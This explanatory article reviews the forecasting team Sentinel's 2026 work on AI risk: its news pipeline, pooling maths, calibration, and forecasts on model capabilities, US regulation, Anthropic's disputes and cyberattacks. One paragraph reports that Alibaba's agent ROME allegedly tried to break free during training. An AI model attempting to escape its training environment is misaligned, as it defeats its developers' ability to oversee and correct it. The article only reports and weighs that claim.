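# Sentinel's forecasts and commentary on advanced AI and AI risk

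## How Sentinel turns a week of AI news into a probability

Sentinel is a small non-profit forecasting team that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophe, such as war, pandemics and harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its leaders are Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and programmer, and Rai Sur, a software engineer who previously co-founded a financial-technology start-up. Every week the team publishes a free brief, the Global Risks Weekly Roundup, that summarises the news and gives probabilities for what may happen next. Each brief is numbered by week and year (#9/2026 is the ninth of 2026), and a coloured mark in its title shows how alarmed the team is.

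Nuño Sempere, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge and a forecaster with the pen name belikewater sign the brief (Sempere, Kapur and colleagues, 2026, *Sentinel Minutes*, audio edition). In July 2026, Sentinel's team page listed five forecasters, including Sempere. Kapur studied medicine and public health and also forecasts for several other groups. Bilge researches AI policy for ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, a connection relevant to Sentinel's forecasts about AI regulation.

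Sentinel began in 2024 with a $10,000 grant. Most of the early updates on its website covered mpox, but the founders were also watching AI. Their examples of events that could escalate into global risks included North Korean missile tests and a joke by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, that the company had already built artificial general intelligence. By November 2025, Sentinel was running on about $300,000 a year and employed five part-time forecasters.

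The two leaders explained their preference for short-term warning in a funding appeal that month, posted under their usernames. In *Sentinel*, rai and NunoSempere (2025) argued that long-range strategy is valuable when it works but often misses details that a team working in days and weeks would catch. They were blunter about detailed scenarios of the AI future, which they think have a poor record once they stack many conditions on one another. Each added condition makes a scenario less likely, and five steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, all happen only 33% of the time. A factor outside the scenario can also overturn it. They gave the example of public anger over water use slowing AI down, much as public worry stopped nuclear power in Germany. The drawback of short-term forecasts is that they provide little information about a danger that builds over a decade. The team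 does not hold strictly to its preference, and some of its AI questions run to 2029 and beyond.

### From the news feed to a question

On Friday 27 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon had wanted the models for "any lawful use", and Anthropic objected that this could cover domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. By Monday, Sempere (2026) had published a forecast based on the dispute in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* #9/2026.

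Sentinel says it starts from millions of news items a week, far more than its team could read. The code that gathers most of them is public, and NunoSempere, in *Eye of Sauron*, lists its main sources as Google News, the news database GDELT, a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's page of current events. Twitter collection was still unfinished in August 2025. The program also collects items from CNN, the technology forum Hacker News, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's feed of presidential actions. A story such as a quarrel between the Pentagon and a famous company appears many times in these sources, so most of the work on it is removing duplicates.

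Language models filter the incoming items, and the program groups similar ones into clusters. A person then reviews the remaining items in a plain text window, opening summaries, filtering by keyword to clear repeats, and marking whole clusters as done. The forecasters discuss the items left after this review.

Sentinel says it looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for their precursors. Much AI news, such as a government's dispute with a software company, can qualify only as a precursor, and only to someone who already has a view of how it might lead to disaster. This is much less true of an outbreak of a new virus, where the path to mass death is familiar. The forecasters never see items that the language models or the human sorter discard, so the choice of AI stories depends heavily on what they classify as a precursor.

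Some harms may show up on forums before they reach a newspaper. For example, rai and NunoSempere say they monitor Reddit for "AI psychosis", meaning cases in which people develop or deepen delusions while talking to a chatbot. They hoped to follow about 100,000 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. At roughly 50 cents for a shallow reading of each, one pass would cost $50,000, a hundred times what they were then spending on AI models in a month. Their solution was to use a cheap model for the initial pass and keep the expensive ones for refinement. By April 2026 the brief linked to a public feed of the results, with a page for AI threats. Sempere rightly presents the feed as an intermediate output, since it consists of leads that the forecasters may or may not take up.

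The team does not always give a probability for the stories it discusses. In March 2026 it considered a report from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, whose AI agent ROME had allegedly tried to break free during training. One forecaster thought this was possible but was puzzled that companies with more powerful agents had reported nothing similar. In #10/2026 Sempere included that doubt and a 57% estimate from Manifold, a prediction market, that ROME really had tried, but no probability from the team itself.

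Knowing in detail how companies train agents helps settle a doubt like that. In their appeal, rai and NunoSempere wrote that the forecasters could use deeper expertise in several areas, including AI and AI safety, Chinese military affairs, biosecurity and satellite imagery. They had in mind paying experts about $2,000 a month. The team already knew something about the industry, since Sempere has consulted for major AI labs and Bilge works on AI policy. The gap was probably in technical knowledge, which matters more for judging a claim about a model's behaviour than for judging a lawsuit.

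The Anthropic dispute suited the team better because it could end in a way that anyone can check. The forecasters chose to predict whether the designation would be reversed by the end of 2027. They thought this could happen through a reconciliation with the administration or a victory in court. Each forecaster gave a probability, and the published result was 72% (65% to 80%).

In the comments below the brief, a reader objected to the deadline, arguing that regulatory uncertainty would do its damage long before 2027 and that a better question was whether the designation would end within about two months. Sempere agreed, replying that the team had been thinking about whether the courts would prove Anthropic right, but that the courts would also have to do so fast enough. The 72% was therefore mostly a forecast about the law, and the forecasters had not estimated whether the company would escape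 serious harm.

They did try to estimate the harm through two conditional questions. If the designation stood, they put the chance that Anthropic would collapse by the end of 2027 at 24% (5% to 50%), and the chance that it would raise money at a higher valuation by the end of 2026 at 34% (19% to 60%). The funding question is flawed because its condition, in the brief's summary, runs to the end of 2027, a year after the funding deadline, so nobody could settle it on time. The main text gives the condition's end date only as "by 2027", which would make more sense if it meant the start of that year.

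Errors like these come with a weekly schedule, and the team corrects some of them. In #15/2026, Sempere corrected the previous week's median date for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) from 2039 to 2031.

### How several estimates become one figure

Sempere told readers that the aggregate probability in Sentinel's brief is the geometric mean of estimates by the team's own forecasters, and that the range in brackets runs from the lowest individual estimate to the highest. Readers had been guessing at what the figures meant. One of them, commenting on #9/2026, had half believed that "forecasters estimate" referred to prediction markets, and could not tell whether the range covered the middle half of the estimates or all of them.

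The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. If two forecasters put the probability of an event at 5% and 40%, the geometric mean is √(0.05 × 0.40) = √0.02, or 14.1%, while the arithmetic mean is 22.5%.

Sempere's reply doesn't make clear whether the team pools probabilities or odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so 5% becomes 0.05/0.95 ≈ 0.053 and 40% becomes 0.40/0.60 ≈ 0.667. Their geometric mean is about 0.187, which converts back to a probability of 15.8% (0.187/1.187). This is close to the 14.1% from pooling probabilities, but a more basic difference between the methods appears when the same two people forecast that the event will *not* happen, at 95% and 60%.

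| Pooling rule | Event happens | Event does not happen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 22.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 14.1% | 75.5% | 89.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 15.8% | 84.2% | 100% |

Taking the geometric mean of the probabilities gives pooled figures for the two outcomes that add up to only 89.6%, so the answer depends on whether the question asks if something will happen or if it won't. Likewise, the pooled estimates that Anthropic's designation would end and that it would stand would add up to less than 100%. Rescaling the two pooled figures to sum to 100% fixes this and gives exactly the geometric mean of the odds (14.1 divided by 89.6 is 15.8%). The choice of method matters little when the forecasters nearly agree. The lowest and highest estimates in the Anthropic forecast, 65% and 80%, pool to 72.1% using probabilities and 73.2% using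 odds.

For rare events, whether forecasts are averaged as probabilities or odds hardly matters either, but using a geometric rather than an arithmetic mean matters a great deal. A geometric mean works on ratios, so moving an estimate from 1% to 0.5% lowers the result by the same proportion as moving it from 40% to 20%. If the forecaster at 5% in the example drops to 0.5%, the geometric mean falls from 14.1% to 4.5%, while the arithmetic mean falls only from 22.5% to 20.3%. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero.

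Using the geometric mean makes some sense. A forecast of one in a thousand is a much stronger claim than a forecast of one in twenty, and an arithmetic mean that includes one alarmed forecaster almost erases the difference. But the geometric mean has a drawback for a team that aims to warn people, because a lone forecaster who sees a real danger early moves the published figure less than they would with an arithmetic mean. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 0.1%, the geometric mean is 1% and the arithmetic mean is about 5%.

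A dollar forecast in #16/2026 shows the same downward pull. Forecasters estimated the damage from a cyberattack that had a 5% chance of being reached or exceeded within a year. Sempere gave an aggregate of $78 billion ($10 billion to $300 billion), "with a median of $100B". The median is presumably the middle forecaster's answer, since the median of the damage itself could not be above the 95th percentile, and $78 billion is presumably the geometric mean. The lowest answer was a tenth of the middle one and the highest was only three times as large, so the lowest affects the geometric mean more.

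The brackets reduce the problem, because readers can still see the most alarmed estimate, but they are easy to misread. A range of 5% to 50% means that the lowest forecast was 5% and the highest was 50%, not that the team expects the true probability to fall in that range with some stated confidence. One forecaster can widen the range, and it tends to widen as more people answer. Sentinel does not print how many did, but given the size of the team, the number is probably around five.

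Sometimes the published figures also indicate where the other estimates fell. For the collapse of Anthropic, pooling only the lowest and highest estimates would give 16% using probabilities or 19% using odds. The published figure was 24%, so the estimates in between must have been above 24% on the whole, and the forecaster at 5% lowered the combined figure.

### The calibration record

Whether to trust such figures depends on whether events the team calls, say, 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. A reader of #9/2026 asked whether Sentinel had enough settled forecasts to publish calibration figures. Sempere said yes and pointed the reader to a note on Substack, which hosts the brief.

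A few months earlier, rai and NunoSempere had published a calibration chart and an overall Brier score of 0.1777. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 72% scores 0.08 if the event happens and 0.52 if it does not. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

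The number is hard to interpret on its own, as the team admitted, because they do not choose questions for their difficulty. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would be expected to score almost exactly 0.1777 if every event had a 23% or 77% chance of happening, but about 0.02 if every event had a 2% chance. The appeal did not include the number of questions or a separate score for AI.

One suggested yardstick is the score of Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, on AI questions. A comment below *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the Metaculus community a score of 0.127 across all its questions, with a warning that results can differ significantly in categories such as AI. That score is better than Sentinel's, but it would be rash to rank the two on it because the questions were different.

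The brief sometimes includes the results of earlier forecasts. After the US attacked Iran, Sempere recalled that a week earlier the team had given a 66% probability to a strike before April, while the prediction market Polymarket gave 20.5%. That was a good forecast, but it concerned geopolitics and is little evidence of how well the team forecasts AI.

Admirers of Sentinel often cite the older record of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Sempere co-founded and whose members have included Kapur, Bilge and another Sentinel forecaster. Samotsvety won CSET-Foretell, a forecasting competition from a Georgetown University research centre. The blogger Scott Alexander described Samotsvety's relative Brier score as "around twice as good as the next-best team". A relative score compares forecasters on the same questions, so it largely removes the effect of question difficulty, which makes 0.1777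 so hard to interpret. The win is good evidence that the group was unusually skilled.

It belongs to a different team, however, which answered questions set by other people. Sentinel writes its own questions and sometimes uses its own judgment to decide the outcome. For example, a forecast in #8/2026 on deaths from Iranian cyberattacks counted only attacks that the Sentinel team believed were credibly attributed to Iran.

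## Forecasts of new AI models and their capabilities

When Sentinel forecasts what AI models will be able to do, it usually uses a measure from an outside research group, so the forecasters do not have to judge the result themselves. In early February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex in the same week, and both companies claimed that AI had done most of the work of building them. Outsiders have no good way to check that claim. Sempere reported it in #6/2026, but the team instead forecast whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and publishes the results, would find a model with a time horizon of at least 100 hours by the end of the year.

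### Time horizons

METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs a model on the same set. Models fail more often as the tasks get longer, so METR fits a curve to the results and reads off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon. In simple form, the chance that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours is

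P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. If β is 1, for example, the model reaches 80% only on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The hours are always human hours, and a model may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

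In December 2025, METR estimated a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. By early February, GPT-5.2 had the longest horizon at both the 50% and the 80% success rate. Sentinel's forecasters gave a 7.6% chance (3% to 20%) that METR would assess any model at 100 hours or more by the end of 2026. They thought this might happen if growth sped up once horizons reached a full day, or if developers learned to build better scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps. They disagreed about how much an increase in horizons would matter for the economy or for catastrophic risk.

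The low probability was reasonable on the evidence the forecasters had. Going from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 100 hours would take 4.4 doublings, or roughly one every three months in the year after that estimate. Two weeks after the forecast, METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours, three times the figure for Opus 4.5. Reaching 100 hours then required 2.8 doublings in the ten months left, or one every 3.7 months. Taken at face value, the new estimate should have raised the 7.6% considerably. Sempere reported the estimate in #8/2026 but did not give a new probability for the 100-hour question.

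METR called the measurement extremely noisy because the best models were close to solving its whole set of tasks. When a model completes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies among the few longest tasks or beyond them, so one extra success or failure can move the estimate by hours. Some observers took the result as evidence that time horizons were growing faster than exponentially, but others replied that the results for 80% reliability showed this less clearly.

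The shortage of long tasks also affects how Sentinel's question can resolve. To measure a 100-hour horizon (two and a half working weeks) well, METR needs tasks about that long and has to know how long each one takes a person. The question could therefore resolve no even if a capable model arrives, so the 7.6% reflects both whether a model becomes that capable and whether METR can show it in time.

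Anthropic had a similar problem, as some of its tests for dangerous capabilities had become too easy for Opus 4.6. The company therefore surveyed 16 employees to judge whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Sempere also quoted METR's Chris Painter, who wrote that it had become hard to find any question-and-answer test on which models did not score close to the maximum.

METR has since tried a measure in dollars, the "expenditure horizon". *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, an issue of a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes it as the cost above which AI agents become more expensive than people at solving the same problem. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a community project to train a small language model as fast as possible, where people had found speedups of about 1% at an estimated cost of $2,500 each. With up to $10,000 of computing,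 GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 found improvements of 1% to 1.5%, and their expenditure horizons were in the low thousands of dollars. A speedrun is open-ended, so models can't saturate it as they can a fixed set of tasks. However, the results can't be converted into hours and can't settle Sentinel's question.

### Open mathematical problems and superintelligence

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve a problem from FrontierMath: Open Problems, the research group Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch rates the problem "moderately interesting", which ranks below "solid result", "major advance" and "breakthrough" on its scale of how much a solution would matter. In #13/2026, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 67% chance (55% to 85%) that an AI would solve a "solid result" problem by the end of the year.

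The question is well chosen because Epoch graded the problems before anyone knew which ones AI would solve. AI proofs of problems outside the collection don't count, however famous the problems are. But the wording leaves unclear how much human help is allowed, and whether solving a harder problem would count if no model had solved a "solid result" first, though presumably it would.

A week later, Sentinel's forecasters estimated when there would be an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", a question much harder to settle. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, had just brought forward their own dates for superintelligence, mainly because time horizons were growing faster and coding agents were better than they had expected. Sentinel's aggregate range was 2028 to 2050. The median of the individual forecasters' medians, after a correction,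 was 2031.

These dates assume that neither governments nor companies slow AI down and that no catastrophe intervenes. They are therefore earlier than the dates the forecasters would give without those assumptions, unless the forecasters think a slowdown very unlikely. The forecasters also disagreed widely. One forecaster's 10th percentile was 2027, while another's 90th percentile was "never", meaning at least a 10% chance that superintelligence does not arrive. A median is a good choice here because an average of years cannot include "never". The forecast shows what the team broadly believes, but no benchmark covers every cognitive task, so people may argue about the date even after the fact.

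### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Sentinel's questions about the race between companies and countries mostly use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. A plain average would not work, because companies test their models on different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch instead estimates a capability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each benchmark, choosing the values that best explain all the results together. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

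1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose *a* is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model ten points better scores 73%, and one twenty points better scores 88%. Because easy and hard benchmarks share one scale, the index can keep rising after models have saturated the older tests.

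Zero has no particular meaning on Epoch's scale, which is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The scores are estimates and can shift slightly when Epoch adds results or benchmarks. This doesn't matter for a model far from a threshold, but a model half a point above 160 might be below it a month later. Question writers can avoid this ambiguity by specifying which published score counts.

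In #7/2026, the forecasters gave a 12% chance (10% to 18%) that a Chinese model would enter the top three on the ECI by the end of 2026, even if it later dropped out. The Chinese company Zhipu had just released GLM-5, which it trained entirely on Huawei chips. In the next brief, Sempere linked to an argument that Chinese models are further behind than they look, because their makers announce results on benchmarks where they are close to parity and train specifically for those tests. The same models do worse on benchmarks that appear after their release. This somewhat supports a low forecast, but the forecasters disagreed about the size of the gap. In a discussion of a possible AI treaty, one wrote that China was "not that far behind" and another that the US was "quite clearly ahead".

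By the summer, the forecasters had moved to fixed scores. In Sentinel's *US and Iran resumed fighting before renewing ceasefire* (2026), brief #26/2026, they gave a 65% chance (59% to 70%) that a model scoring above 165 would be available to the public before 2027. To count, the model must be open to users both in the US and globally, and free of US export controls.

For that forecast to come true, a company has to train such a model, decide to release it, and be free to offer it abroad. The US government had recently restricted Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the forecasters wondered whether the government might set a ceiling on the capability of public models. If they were, say, 90% sure that a company would build a model above 165 in time, their 65% forecast would imply a 72% chance that such a model, once built, would reach the public without those controls. The remaining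 35% is therefore a poor estimate of the chance that progress stalls. In the same brief, the team guessed that GLM 5.2, an open-source successor to GLM-5, would score between 150 and 155.

### When others catch up with Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to large technology and cybersecurity companies, because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. An open-source model of the same ability would make that restriction largely pointless, since anyone could download it and remove its safeguards. In #15/2026, the forecasters' average estimate for the arrival of such a model was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from 17 May 2026 to 29 May 2028.

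In July, Sentinel estimated a 73% chance (65% to 80%) that a Chinese model would reach the level of Fable by March 2027, defined as an ECI score of 160 or higher. A reader asked in the comments why the team was only 73% sure of this when in April it had expected an open Mythos-level model by December, three months earlier. The reader wondered whether the April threshold had been lower or the forecasters had become more pessimistic.

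Sempere replied that the figures seemed "pretty consistent", and that Mythos and Fable were at a similar level. The reader worked out most of the answer alone on rereading. If the average date of 15 December is a median, the forecasters gave only even odds that the model would exist by then, so a probability of 73% some months later is about what one would expect.

The published range allows a rough check. Assume that the waiting time from the April brief is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This shape suits a date that can slip by years but can only come forward by months. If 15 December is the median, that date and the late end of the range determine the curve. If it is the mean, a lognormal curve through both ends of the range fits surprisingly well, with a mean of about 24 December. The median of that curve is in late September, because a few very late outcomes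 make the mean later.

| Meaning of 15 December 2026 | Chance by 1 March 2027 | Chance by 31 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 65% | 70% |
| Mean | 76% | 79% |

The July figure of 73% falls in the middle of these values. "By March 2027" could mean the beginning or the end of the month, and the April statement that forecasters "on average" expected the model on that date could refer to a median or a mean, but neither ambiguity is large enough to make the figures conflict. The two questions are about different events, so the calculation shows only that the numbers are compatible.

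The July question is easier than the April one in that closed models count, but harder in that the model must be Chinese. A closed Chinese model that scores 160 would count only for the July question, and an open American or European model as good as Mythos would count only for the April one. Some models, such as GLM 5.2, are both Chinese and open, but a company that catches up with the leaders may prefer to keep its best model closed.

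The meaning of "Mythos-level" also changed. In April the team did not define it, and a reader could have taken it to mean general ability or skill at breaking into computers, which was the reason for the alarm. The two do not always improve together. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released the following week, did better than Opus 4.6 on most benchmarks but very slightly worse on CyberGym, a test of hacking. "Mythos" could also refer to more than one version, as Anthropic was already distributing a later one, Mythos 5, by the end of June. An ECI score of 160 removes both ambiguities but measures general ability, so a Chinese model could reach it and still be worse than Mythos at finding security flaws. If the criticism of Chinese benchmark results is right, the model might also be worse in general than its score suggests.

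The 73% is also consistent with the 12% from February, because a place in the top three depends on how fast American companies move, while 160 is a fixed threshold. Chinese developers could reach the level of Fable in early 2027, when a dozen American models have already passed it.

### Whether chips could break the trend

In his reply to the reader, Sempere said that Chinese models would reach Fable's level by default, "if lines continue". The scores in #26/2026 support this. Starting from 150 or 155, GLM 5.2's successors needed another five to ten points to reach 160. The leading models gained 20 points in the 14 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that pace, a Chinese model would reach 160 three and a half to seven months after the end of June, between mid-October 2026 and the end of January 2027.

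He thinks a physical shortage of chips could stop the trend. Developers need chips to train larger models, run experiments and serve users, and a company that has enough for today's model may not have enough for one that needs several times as much computing. Past scores cannot show this risk, which is a reason to keep the probability well below 100% even though the simple projection meets the deadline with at least two months to spare.

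The news in Sentinel's earlier briefs is mixed on whether Chinese AI companies can get enough chips. Zhipu trained its flagship model GLM-5 without American chips, and in January the Chinese government conditionally allowed DeepSeek to buy Nvidia's H200. But in March, US prosecutors charged three people over the sale of about $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling on that scale adds to the supply, but buyers would have little reason to take the risk if they could get enough chips legally.

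Chinese companies can also save computing power by learning from American models. In February, Anthropic accused three of them of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the week before #14/2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent. One forecaster thought the leak very significant because anyone could now combine Claude Code's scaffolding with open models. Better scaffolding would help more with practical work than with reaching a threshold on the ECI, and distillation is most useful to a company that is behind. Both make it more plausible that Chinese models reach a fixed score like 160 than that they overtake the leaders.

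It is unclear how much the 73% forecast already reflects the chip argument. Sempere said he had been wondering more about the supply, but he wrote his longer thread on it after the forecast was published, in response to the reader's question. The other forecasters' reasons are not public. The reader suggested having an AI agent search the old briefs for pairs of forecasts like these, which would make it easier to tell whether the team had changed its mind or only the question.

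On 6 December 2026, more than three weeks remained before the deadlines for the 100-hour horizon, the Chinese place in the top three, the "solid result" and the public model above 165. Any of these questions can resolve as yes early, but none can resolve as no until the year ends. The April forecast has no deadline. The forecasters will not have been wrong if no open model is as good as Mythos by 15 December, because they assigned considerable probability to 2027 and some to 2028. The July forecast will be easier to score because it has both a threshold and a deadline.

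## Forecasts of AI policy, company disputes and AI-related harm

In 2026, the US government began to intervene in whether companies could release powerful AI models. In April, President Trump told an interviewer that there should be government safeguards for AI and a kill switch for some AI agents, as Sempere noted in #16/2026. Within a month, the White House was considering a much more specific measure.

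### Government review of new models

In early May, Fortune (2026) reported that the administration might have officials review AI models before their release, which would reverse its hands-off approach to the industry. The administration also wanted first access to new models for military intelligence. On 7 May, Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the proposed reviews to drug approval. According to X-Risk Daily (2026), a digest of news about catastrophic risks, a White House official later dismissed talk of an executive order as "speculation".

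On 11 May, Sentinel's forecasters gave a 32% chance (27% to 40%) that the federal government would "regulate the release of all new AI models from frontier laboratories" by the midterm elections on 3 November. Either an executive order or legislation would count. Sempere and colleagues published the estimate in #19/2026, and X-Risk Daily repeated it two days later.

Forecasters had good reasons to stay well below 50%. Legal experts doubted that the president could impose such reviews without Congress, and Congress had less than six months to act. Voluntary testing was also expanding. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had just agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did.

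On 21 May, Trump abruptly put off signing the order because he didn't want anything to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. By then the order was expected only to encourage voluntary review, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). The final order kept that approach. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explained in June that officials would use a classified process to decide which models the order covered, and developers could then choose whether to offer the government early access.

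The order does not meet the terms of Sentinel's question on any natural reading, because a voluntary offer is not regulation and the order covers only the models that officials select. The bills before Congress in late June would not have met them either. One would have made developers report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents, and another would have let cloud companies alert the government to suspected foreign misuse. No binding rule on all frontier releases appears to have followed by 3 November, so the question almost certainly resolved as no. If so, a 32% forecast has a Brier score of 0.10.

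The published question did not define "regulate", which could still have caused trouble. Metaculus asked a similar question with stricter definitions but an easier test. Its criteria, which *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* quotes for a play-money market, require "at least one new AI safety requirement" on any private developer or deployer by the end of the year, so one rule for one kind of company could be enough. Even so, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at only 21% in late July, and the site listed the "watered down" order as a reason for lower odds. By then, the probability for Sentinel's harder question should have been well below the 32% from May.

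The forecasters were more sceptical about international rules. In #20/2026, after the US and China had discussed AI guardrails, they gave a 21% chance (15% to 35%) that the two governments would announce an AI arrangement with reciprocal commitments or norms before 2027. They gave an 8.7% chance (5% to 15%) that, by the same deadline, the US would publicly support an international AI body that included China and resembled the International Atomic Energy Agency. The first condition is fairly easy to meet, because the two sides need only "clearly imply" what they expect of each other.

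### The restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

The new order let companies refuse a review, but the government was also using export controls, an older power, to restrict Anthropic. X-Risk Daily reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American customers evidently lost access too, since the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations again later in June.

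OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. The company called this a short-term step and objected to making such a process "the long-term default". The White House was also reportedly pressing Meta to agree to reviews.

In #26/2026, Sentinel argued that the restriction on OpenAI was evidence that the government had genuine security concerns and was not acting only out of animosity. The administration had been in open conflict with Anthropic since February, so until OpenAI was also restricted, an obvious explanation for the Fable ban was that it continued that conflict.

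The inference is sound, though limited. Suppose someone thought the two motives equally likely, and saw a 60% chance that the government would restrict OpenAI if it was worried about security but only a 20% chance if it simply disliked Anthropic. The news about GPT-5.6 would then raise their probability of the security motive from 50% to 75%. These numbers are only illustrative, but almost any plausible ones would also raise that probability.

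How far it should move is less clear, because the government gave Anthropic an order but OpenAI a request. Officials may have been worried about both models and still been harsher to a company they disliked. Wanting first access to new models would also explain both restrictions, and that is not quite the same as fearing what the public might do with them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reported both the end of the Fable 5 restrictions and the limits on GPT-5.6. The forecasters had been right not to treat restricted access as permanent. In April they gave a 73% chance (51% to 90%) that before 2027 Anthropic would release to the general public a model that beat Mythos Preview, the first version, on most of the coding and agentic benchmarks examined. Fable 5.2 almost certainly meets that test. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) announced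 that Fable 5.2 was generally available and described it and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

### An election, a lawsuit and a blacklisted company

In January 2026, the forecasters gave a 66% chance that Alex Bores would lose the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Bores co-authored New York's RAISE Act, one of the few laws anywhere that deal with catastrophic risks from AI, and rival AI interests spent millions of dollars for and against him. He finished second to Micah Lasher in June. The forecast scores 0.12, which is good but weak evidence of skill, since someone who knew only the number of serious candidates might also have bet against him. His defeat leaves the RAISE Act in place, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026).

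Sentinel's forecasters gave a 31% chance (15% to 40%) that Elon Musk would win at least $40 billion in his lawsuit against OpenAI. A $10 billion award would count as a no. If they thought he had an even chance of winning anything, they must have given a 62% chance that a win would be worth at least $40 billion. By mid-May, the trial was in its third week and Musk's lawyers had presented testimony and private messages that portrayed Sam Altman as untrustworthy. Such evidence may help to establish wrongdoing, but it is much less useful for predicting the size of an award.

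Anthropic has fared worse in its court dispute with the Pentagon than the forecasters expected. In March, they gave a 72% chance that the company's designation as a supply-chain risk would be reversed by the end of 2027. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

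The question could still resolve yes through a further appeal or a reconciliation, with more than a year left. But 72% now looks too high because the company has lost an important round. The question also does not cover the case where a court strikes down one of the two designations and leaves the other in force.

A reader of Sentinel's brief proposed a two-month deadline for the question, and Sempere called this a good point. The deadline would have made the question more useful in March. With that deadline, the question would have resolved as no if it covered the designation that the appeals court later upheld.

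The company's fundraising showed no sign of the damage that the reader expected from the uncertainty. By 1 June, a new funding round had valued Anthropic above OpenAI. On 19 November it went public in the largest such offering on record, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). It sold about $81 billion of shares and finished its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. In March, the forecasters had put the chance of a higher valuation in 2026 at 34% if the designation stood, and the chance of collapse at 24%. They seem to have overestimated how much investors would care about the designation. The company might have been worth still more without it, but that is a much smaller harm than collapse.

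After the funding round, the forecasters gave a 35% chance (20% to 51%) that Anthropic would be worth at least 50% more than OpenAI on 1 June 2027. The wide range is understandable, as both companies' valuations can change quickly.

### Cyberattacks after Mythos

Claude Mythos also led the team to forecast harm directly. In the days after Anthropic announced it, the Bank of England said it was testing the risks of AI to the financial system, and German banks were examining Mythos with the authorities. On 20 April, the forecasters estimated the chance of two outcomes within a year:

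| Outcome by 20 April 2027 | Pooled estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack or campaign causes more than $15 billion in damage | 14% | 5% to 25% |
| A cyberattack or campaign causes the S&P 500 to close at least 27% lower within ten trading days | 1.6% | 1% to 3.5% |

The upper end of the second range is 3.5% in the brief's summary but 3% in its main text.

The forecasters cited three email worms from the early 2000s, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as precedents for damage above $15 billion. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. These worms arrived as email attachments and, when opened, searched the computer for addresses and sent themselves to them. If each infected computer infects more than one other on average, the number of infections grows exponentially until people patch their machines or the worm runs out of new ones to infect. Most of the cost comes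 from cleanup and lost working time. Estimates are rough because they add up small costs across a huge number of computers to reach a very large total.

Three such events in about 25 years would imply an annual chance of around 11%, not far below the team's 14%. However, all three happened within a few years of each other, when many people were new to email and defences were poor. The forecasters can justify 14% only if they think conditions have become unusually dangerous again, which might happen if a tool finds security flaws faster than people can fix them. In May, Sentinel cited an estimate that less than 1% of the vulnerabilities found by Mythos had been patched, along with reports that Mythos's power might have been exaggerated.

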